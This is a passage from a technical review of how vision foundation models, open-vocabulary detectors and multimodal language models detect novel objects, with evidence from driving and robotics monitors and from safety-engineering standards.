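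Their study also shows that the similarities alone offer no general fix for the elephant problem. They distinguish the level of the best match (0.20 for the elephant) from its sharpness, which is how far it stands out from the average over the list (0.025). Adding the same amount to every similarity changes the level but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score based on probabilities ignores the level. On ImageNet, sharpness separated known from novel images better than level did, which fits Miller and colleagues' finding that probabilities beat raw similarities there. On a set of bird species, level was far better. Max logit, which uses the level, accepted 2 per cent of novel images, while the highest probability accepted 23 per cent. Each of the seven detectors accepted more than 80 per cent of novel images on at least one known set.

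De la Jara and colleagues propose converting the level, the sharpness and an existing score into percentiles among known images, then using the lowest of the three. When the existing score was the highest probability, this cut the average share of novel images accepted from 42.6 to 30.5 per cent. The image and text encoders stayed the same, so the way the detector had used the similarities caused that part of the error.

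### Object detectors with an open vocabulary

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a scene and labels them. Open-vocabulary detectors match each box against a list of names, as CLIP does with a whole image. Miller and colleagues tested seven of them on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled classes, after removing the names of the objects in each image from the list. The detectors produced between about 20 and 300 wrong boxes per image. Most had low confidence, but so did many correct boxes in the ordinary test, where no names were removed. With a confidence threshold that kept 95 per cent of the correct boxes, only about one accepted box in five was correct, even for the best detector.

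These detectors can also fail to draw a box around an unlisted object. According to *From Open Vocabulary to Open World* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), they give an unlisted object the closest name if it resembles a known class (near novelty) and ignore it if it doesn't (far novelty), because a region that matches no name well enough counts as background. The paper does not measure the two kinds of failure separately.

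They proposed a remedy for each. For objects that the detector ignores, they add one more vector to the list, the pseudo-unknown embedding:

w_U = w₀ − α w̄ / ‖w̄‖

Here w₀ is the vector for the word "object", w̄ is the average of the vectors for the known names, and α sets how much of that average to subtract. The word "object" alone also matches known objects, and the subtraction shifts its vector away from them.

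To handle objects that get a wrong name, the method trains a small network for each known class, using image features at several scales. The network maps regions showing that class close to a fixed point, its anchor, and everything else away from it. If a region matches a known name but lies far from all the anchors, the system relabels it as unknown.

Li and colleagues built this on YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, and kept its weights frozen. In the first stage of a test made from COCO and PASCAL VOC, the share of unknown objects found rose from 16.6 to 73.5 per cent, and performance on known classes barely changed. The table shows results from the first stage of a harder test on nuScenes, a set of street scenes recorded from cars. The known classes in that test were types of vehicle.

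| Version | Unknown objects found | Unknown objects given a known name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO-World with the extra name "object" | 2.1% | 12,316 |
| Pseudo-unknown embedding only | 24.5% | 18,241 |
| Anchors only | 28.8% | 1,653 |
| Both | 45.5% | 1,724 |

All versions except the first also adjusted the vectors for the known names to suit the driving images. This explains some of the gain and probably the extra wrong names in the second row. The anchors removed most of those extra names.

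This is better evidence about representation than the benchmark scores alone suggest. Neither remedy involved training on labelled unknown objects or changing the detector's features, so many of these objects must already have had distinct features that the original matching did not use. The remaining 54.5 per cent could be due to any of the three causes.

The share of unknown objects found is a generous measure, because it does not penalise boxes around things that nobody would call an object. *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zohar, Lozano and colleagues, 2023) makes this criticism and adds that the "unknown" objects in COCO-based tests, such as benches and giraffes, are unlikely to be new to a pretrained model. In its experiments, simply prompting another open-vocabulary detector with a generic name for objects found 69 per cent of the unknowns in such tests,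 close to the ceiling. The same approach did badly on specialised images such as X-rays, surgical scenes and aerial photographs.

Better encoders may not solve the problem of near novelty, either. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) report that stronger encoders can make a classifier more prone to accept lookalikes with high confidence. Their remedy resembles the anchors in that it checks whether an image has enough evidence for the predicted class, instead of applying one threshold to all classes.

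### What multimodal language models add

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text and answers in words. In January 2026, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, used one to improve CLIP's list. For near novelty, they show the model LLaVA a typical image of each known class along with its name, and ask for visually similar things from other categories. The example answers in their prompt for "husky dog" are a gray wolf, a black stone and a red panda. These names join CLIP's list as outliers, and CLIP scores each new image by

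S(x) = (highest probability of a known name) − 0.25 × (highest probability of an outlier name)

A low score is a sign of novelty. LLaVA is not given the image that CLIP has to assess, so the test measures how well LLaVA can guess what might appear, not whether it can recognise that something is new.

The test used two small groups of ImageNet classes, one of 10 and one of 20, and each group served in turn as the known classes and the novel ones. With suggestions from a language model that saw no images, the share of novel images accepted as known was 7.0 per cent in one direction and 6.4 per cent in the other. LLaVA's suggestions lowered these figures to 3.8 and 5.2 per cent. When Xu and colleagues put the true names of the novel classes on the list instead, the share fell to 0.2 per cent in both directions. This last result is the most useful for the question of representation, because it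 shows that CLIP's embeddings already separated these classes almost perfectly and that nearly all the remaining error came from not having the right names.

For far novelty, the method failed at first because LLaVA kept suggesting things similar to the image it had been shown. Xu and colleagues then generated a picture of something unrelated and showed LLaVA that instead, but the gains were still small. Averaged over sets of birds, cars, food and pets, 1.4 per cent of novel images passed as known, against 1.6 per cent for max logit with no extra names, and max logit did better on birds and pets. With all of ImageNet as the known set, more than 57 per cent of novel images still passed.

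A model can fail even when the names are well chosen, because it matches images to them poorly. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) argues that unreliable similarities between images and text are a key cause of failure, along with missing knowledge about novel classes.

A more direct approach is to show a multimodal model the new image and see whether it rejects the listed names. Kisel and colleagues gave four such models all 1,000 ImageNet names and told them to choose one. Annotators had found no object from these classes in 1,345 of the relabelled images. GPT-4o answered with a name outside the list for 16.4 per cent of these images, Qwen3-VL for 24.2 per cent and InternVL3.5 for 2.5 per cent. All of the models left the list more often for these images than for others, but an off-list answer is only weak evidence that an image contains no listed object. GPT-4o left the list for 5.3 per cent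 of all the images, and the figures imply that only about one in eight of its off-list answers concerned an image with no listed object. Because the instructions told the models to stay on the list, a model may also have given the nearest listed name even when it detected that none fitted.

Models often choose a wrong answer even when they can choose "none of the above". *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos. The models stayed about as confident as before and gave the remaining wrong answers much more probability than "none of the above". Unless prompted to consider that every option might be wrong, nearly all the models rejected the options close to 0 per cent of the time. They chose "none of the above" more often on questions they had originally answered correctly, which suggests that being able to answer a question helps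 a model detect that the right answer is missing. But they still usually failed to reject the options on those questions, and lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain that failure.

Tests need to include each question both with and without its answer among the options, because a model that always replied "none of the above" would otherwise get a perfect score. *Dr. No* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives credit only when a model answers the solvable version of a question and declines the unsolvable one.

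### Odd combinations and invented objects

Tests with altered images are closer to the problem of novel combinations. *CounterCount* (2026) asked 16 models to count parts of familiar things, both in ordinary images and in synthetic images where the number of parts had been changed. The models' accuracy fell from 91.6 per cent on the ordinary images to 49.5 per cent on the altered ones, while people stayed close to perfect. Most wrong answers gave the usual number. When the researchers redirected the models' attention to the relevant part of the image, the answers moved towards the number actually shown. The visual evidence was therefore at least partly available inside the models, but what they had learned about the usual number outweighed it. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) also found that errors on altered images often repeated the usual answer, especially in counting.

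Some kinds of oddity are much harder for models than others. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models, including GPT-4.1 and a version of Gemini, did fairly well when an object was in the wrong setting. They did worst when an object had a strange function or state, such as a banana serving as a phone, and most scored close to chance. The models may represent the banana, hand and ear correctly but fail when reasoning about what the person is doing. The accuracy figures do not show whether the failure lies in representation or reasoning. The models named in these tests are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the error rates may be out of date.

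In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 37 CLIP-style models on images of 560 unusual concepts. They counted a concept as recognised if the image's similarity to the correct name exceeded a threshold set on ordinary images. On the harder images, average recognition rose from 22.8 per cent for models released in 2021 to 52.4 per cent for those from 2025, with a drop in 2023. No model reached 60 per cent. Low scores were to be expected, because the researchers chose the harder images partly for how poorly an early CLIP model matched them with their names. A low score also does not show that the image encoder missed the object, since the text encoder may have a poor vector for an unfamiliar name.

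In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of 30 known objects, 30 mixtures, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and 30 objects designed to resemble nothing real. They gave each object a made-up name, showed it to five multimodal models and asked the models to name altered versions. The models used the made-up names most readily for the wholly new objects, less for the mixtures and least for the known objects. They may have recognised the new objects as new, or they may only have had no existing word to use instead.

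The models also applied the new names too broadly. When Tür and colleagues deformed an object's shape or removed parts, people soon stopped accepting the name, while most models remained neutral or agreed. The researchers also showed Qwen2-VL pairs of completely different objects and asked whether both could have the same name. It gave a rating of 6 out of 7, meaning "agree", for 30 per cent of the pairs, most often when the second object was wholly new. This could be because the encoder gives different new objects similar embeddings, or because the model has a general tendency to agree. Training a probe to distinguish the paired objects using their image embeddings would help to separate the two explanations.

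## Evidence from driving and robotics

Driving and robotics are a harder test of novelty detection than single photographs. A street scene can contain dozens of objects, so if the detector scores the image as a whole, a familiar car can mask an unfamiliar object beside it. The detector also has to flag the object early enough for the vehicle or robot to react, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. The danger often comes from a familiar object in an unusual place, which a detector of new categories isn't designed to flag.

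Tesla's Autopilot disengaged behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, while the car's display showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the vehicle. Other Teslas braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such cases semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of familiar things. They point out that common driving datasets such as BDD100K do not distinguish working traffic lights from lights that a car should ignore. Training on those labels therefore does not reward a network for representing the difference.

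### Judging a scene from a list of objects

Elhafsi and colleagues rebuilt both situations in CARLA, a driving simulator. They put stop signs on billboards in 16 scenes and traffic lights on trucks in 18. In 15 more, an airplane, a boat, an elephant, a robot or a train appeared in the next lane. Another 20 scenes had only ordinary stop signs or traffic lights. The simulated car followed a route and obeyed any sign or light it detected, so the anomalies made it stop in places such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway.

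Their monitor checked the camera image twice a second. An open-vocabulary detector, OWL-ViT, turned the image into a list of objects with a few words of context, such as "near the road". A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then assessed whether each object was common on the road, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. Finally, it labelled the whole scene normal or anomalous. The prompt included a worked example of a pedestrian with a bright green balloon, which a car might mistake for a green light.

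For comparison, they tested Mahalanobis distance and SCOD, two detectors that use the features of an ordinary object detector. SCOD estimates the uncertainty of the object detector's predictions.

| Monitor | Stop signs on billboards | Traffic lights on trucks | Strange objects | All anomalies | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 92% | 22% |
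| Language model, correct descriptions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 48% | 21% |

Elhafsi and colleagues' counting method inflates the detection rates. They counted an anomaly as detected if the monitor raised an alarm at any point while the anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms per observation. At two observations a second, a false-alarm rate of 22 per cent means a false alarm about every 2.3 seconds. A monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch about 92 per cent of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The language model probably did better than chance, since Mahalanobis distance had almost the same false-alarm rate but caught only about half as many anomalies.

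Most of the errors came from the list of objects. OWL-ViT sometimes described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard when there was no billboard in the scene. When Elhafsi and colleagues substituted correct descriptions, the language model caught every anomaly. This doesn't show whether OWL-ViT confused real signs with pictured ones in its encoder or when matching images to text. The simulator's graphics may also have contributed, because OWL-ViT was trained on real photographs.

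The language model's reasoning was also fragile. In one scene, it classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal, with the explanation that a self-driving car "should be able to recognize and obey stop signs". Listing the same objects in a different order reversed the classification.

The monitors also caught different problems. In the ordinary scenes, Elhafsi and colleagues tested how well each monitor caught the object detector's mistakes. SCOD, with its threshold set to allow many false alarms, caught 80 per cent of the mistakes and raised false alarms 46 per cent of the time. The language model caught only 9 per cent and raised false alarms 42 per cent of the time. It could judge whether a described scene made sense, but it could not check whether the description was accurate.

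### When an alarm does not predict failure

Elhafsi and colleagues ran a second experiment with a simulated robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. The arm used CLIPort, a control system trained by imitation on many tabletop tasks. In some runs, the researchers added an object that looked nothing like the blocks or bowls, and in others a lookalike, such as a spatula with a square purple head when the blocks were purple. The language model received a correct description of the objects and had to decide whether any of them might confuse the robot.

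It flagged 86 per cent of the lookalikes and 16 per cent of the other objects, which is close to human judgement. An autoencoder, a network that flags images it cannot reconstruct well, flagged 51 per cent of the lookalikes and 24 per cent of the other objects.

However, the language model's alarms did not predict whether the robot would fail. In the 250 runs with a lookalike, the model raised an alarm in 83 per cent of the failures and 90 per cent of the successes. The robot failed in about 30 per cent of runs even with nothing added to the table, often by reaching repeatedly for empty space. A monitor can therefore correctly flag a confusing object without helping much to predict what the robot will do. The prompt also told the model to flag any similarity "just in case", which would have increased alarms in successful runs.

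### A fast check and a slow one

Running a language model on every image is too slow for a moving robot. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a fast check to decide when to run one.

The fast check stores embeddings of observations from normal operation and compares each new observation with them. The simplest version of its score is

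s(z) = −maxᵢ cos(z, zᵢ)

where z is the new embedding and the zᵢ are the stored ones. This is a form of nearest-neighbour distance that uses angles. A high score means that nothing similar is in the store. The usual threshold is the score that 95 per cent of the stored observations stay below when each is compared with all the others.

In the main version, z is a text embedding. OWL-ViT lists the objects in the image, and MPNet, a small language model, embeds the list together with a description of the robot's task. The check can therefore respond to a new arrangement of familiar objects if the list describes the arrangement, but not to anything OWL-ViT leaves out.

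If the fast check raises an alarm, a larger language model decides whether the robot should continue or switch to one of several safe alternatives. The robot has to keep moving in the meantime without ruling out any of those alternatives, so its planner computes a path to each safe region and requires all the paths to be identical for the first K seconds, where K is the longest time the answer should take. The robot follows this shared stretch until the answer arrives, which usually means slowing down.

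Sinha and colleagues measured the delays on a computer small enough for a drone to carry, with the larger models running remotely.

| Step | Average time | Distance covered by a car at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OWL-ViT and MPNet together | 0.053 s | 0.7 m |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step | 3.1 s | 43 m |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 18.9 s | 262 m |

The fast check could run about 19 times a second. The slow step used GPT-3.5, with K set to 4.3 seconds, which was long enough for 95 per cent of its replies in a test of 500 queries. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 but less accurate. In a text-only test about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a safe alternative in 89 per cent of dangerous situations and 10 per cent of harmless ones, compared with 82 and 28 per cent for GPT-3.5. Newer models may be both faster and more accurate, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

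They then flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. When another drone was already on the box, it diverted to a blue one, and when both boxes were occupied, it went to a holding area. Drones on the ground had appeared in the normal data, so the novelty was their position on the landing site. A keyboard on the ground, which had not appeared in that data, also set off the fast check, but GPT-3.5 correctly classified it as harmless and the drone landed.

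These flights show that the method can work on a real machine, but they covered only a few situations. To choose the drone's threshold, Sinha and colleagues also used recordings with unfamiliar objects and blocked landing sites, so they knew something in advance about what the detector would face.

### False alarms on new roads

Sinha and colleagues also tried the fast check on the CARLA driving scenes, using CLIP's image embeddings instead of a list of objects. This is the closest of their experiments to Dietterich's proposal, because it represents the scene with a foundation model and detects novelty with a simple distance.

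| Embeddings | Stored images | Anomalies detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, from images | Include the test routes | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, from images | Exclude the test routes | 99% | 57% |
| Mistral, from correct object lists | Include the test routes | 95% | 5% |
| Mistral, from correct object lists | Exclude the test routes | 96% | 19% |

CLIP did well when the store contained ordinary images of the same roads. This makes the task fairly easy, because the detector can compare a billboard scene with the same stretch of road without the billboard. When Sinha and colleagues removed those routes from the store, the threshold that had worked on familiar roads produced false alarms on more than half of the ordinary images.

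CLIP's embeddings separated the new roads from the old ones, and the detector detected the difference. In that sense, both of Dietterich's claims held, but the result was nearly useless for driving because an unfamiliar street is not a hazard. An encoder that represents more of the world also represents more irrelevant differences, and distance alone cannot separate them from the relevant ones.

Mistral, a larger language model than MPNet, was less sensitive to the change of route because object lists leave out most of a street's appearance. Its false alarms nearly quadrupled, perhaps because the new routes had new mixtures of objects, although Sinha and colleagues describe the text-based approach as unaffected by differences in appearance. Mistral's good results also depended on correct lists. With the test routes in the store, its accuracy was 0.94 using correct lists but at most 0.70 using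 OWL-ViT's own.

MPNet's accuracy generally fell as the number of objects in the image increased, while Mistral's stayed about the same. One odd object probably has less effect on a small model's embedding when the rest of a long list is ordinary.

### What safety engineers can rely on

In his talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) credited deep learning and vision foundation models with "major improvements" in detecting anomalies. His slides include no measurements, but the benchmark results with DINOv3 support his assessment. He also warned, as in his other 2025 talk, that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty.

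His National Academies committee was more cautious about foundation models. It listed as an open research question how much training on "massive collections of images from unrelated tasks" would reduce the risk of missing novelty. It also called for public benchmarks for novelty detection in safety-critical systems, where few datasets exist.

These systems have to meet a standard far above anything in the experiments. According to Frueh, the committee's chair, George Pappas, says that many machine-learning researchers are satisfied with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, while safety engineers would like an error rate of one in a billion. Dietterich gives one death in 100 million hours as an example of an acceptable risk for an automated truck on a freeway.

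To see what that demands, suppose a truck meets a dangerous novelty once in 1,000 hours, and one in ten of those it misses causes a death. The detector could then miss only one in 10,000, even if nothing else ever went wrong. Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor missed one in twelve. The encounter and death rates here are invented, but more realistic ones would probably not close so large a gap, so a real truck would need other safeguards.

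The National Academies committee therefore wants the vehicle to respond to uncertainty before it has identified the object. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the vehicle should slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night. If the object is novel and looks able to move, the vehicle should keep well away from it. These responses reduce the harm from a wrong label, but they depend on some part of the system detecting that the object's identity is uncertain.

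The committee also recommends an "outer loop" after deployment, in which engineers collect images of each novelty, retrain the vision system and change the planner if necessary. An object that the system never flags may not enter this loop, so Dietterich suggests looking for near misses as well as novel objects. Extreme braking or passing too close to something can reveal a hazard that the encoder failed to represent.

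Some near misses are harder to find. If a pedestrian jumps out of the way and the car passes at the required distance of two metres, the car's records show nothing wrong. Dietterich proposes using causal models to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put, but he calls this an unstudied problem.

### Which part of the system failed?

A crash or a successful drive rarely reveals whether the encoder, the detector or the planner was responsible. In 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the perception system kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed braking.

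The encoder may have given a person pushing a bicycle an unstable embedding, close to several known categories. Alternatively, the embedding may have been distinctive, but the classifier had no suitable label for it. The planner may also have been at fault, since the label "unknown object" already indicates novelty and should have been enough reason to slow down. The sequence of labels is consistent with all of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

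The Tesla incidents are similarly ambiguous. Elhafsi and colleagues observe that they "defy blame-assignment to a specific component", because the traffic lights on the truck really were traffic lights. The encoder might have represented the truck and the lights well while the planner used only the label "traffic light". The encoder might equally have given carried and mounted lights nearly the same embedding. A probe trained to tell the two apart would help show which happened, but using one would require access to the car's network.

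Success can be as hard to interpret as failure. Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 drone flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared, and compared three planners that all relied on the same slow model to choose a safe region. Their own planner reached the chosen region every time. A planner that kept safe alternatives open but ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23 per cent of flights, and one that looked for an alternative only after the model answered succeeded in 15 per cent. The drone's observations were text, so no vision encoder was involved. Someone who saw only the landings and crashes might have mistaken these differences in planning for differences in the drone's ability to recognise danger.

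That experiment isolates the planner because the researchers changed nothing else. Road-anomaly benchmarks such as SegmentMeIfYouCan leave out the planner and test whether a detector can mark unexpected objects in photographs, but a poor score could come from either the encoder or the detector. Failures in real vehicles are harder to trace to one component. A typical design in the National Academies report has eight vision components, whose outputs are combined before any planning begins. To find which part failed after an incident, investigators would need a record of the embeddings, novelty scores and planned paths from the seconds before it, and a way to rerun the system with one part replaced.
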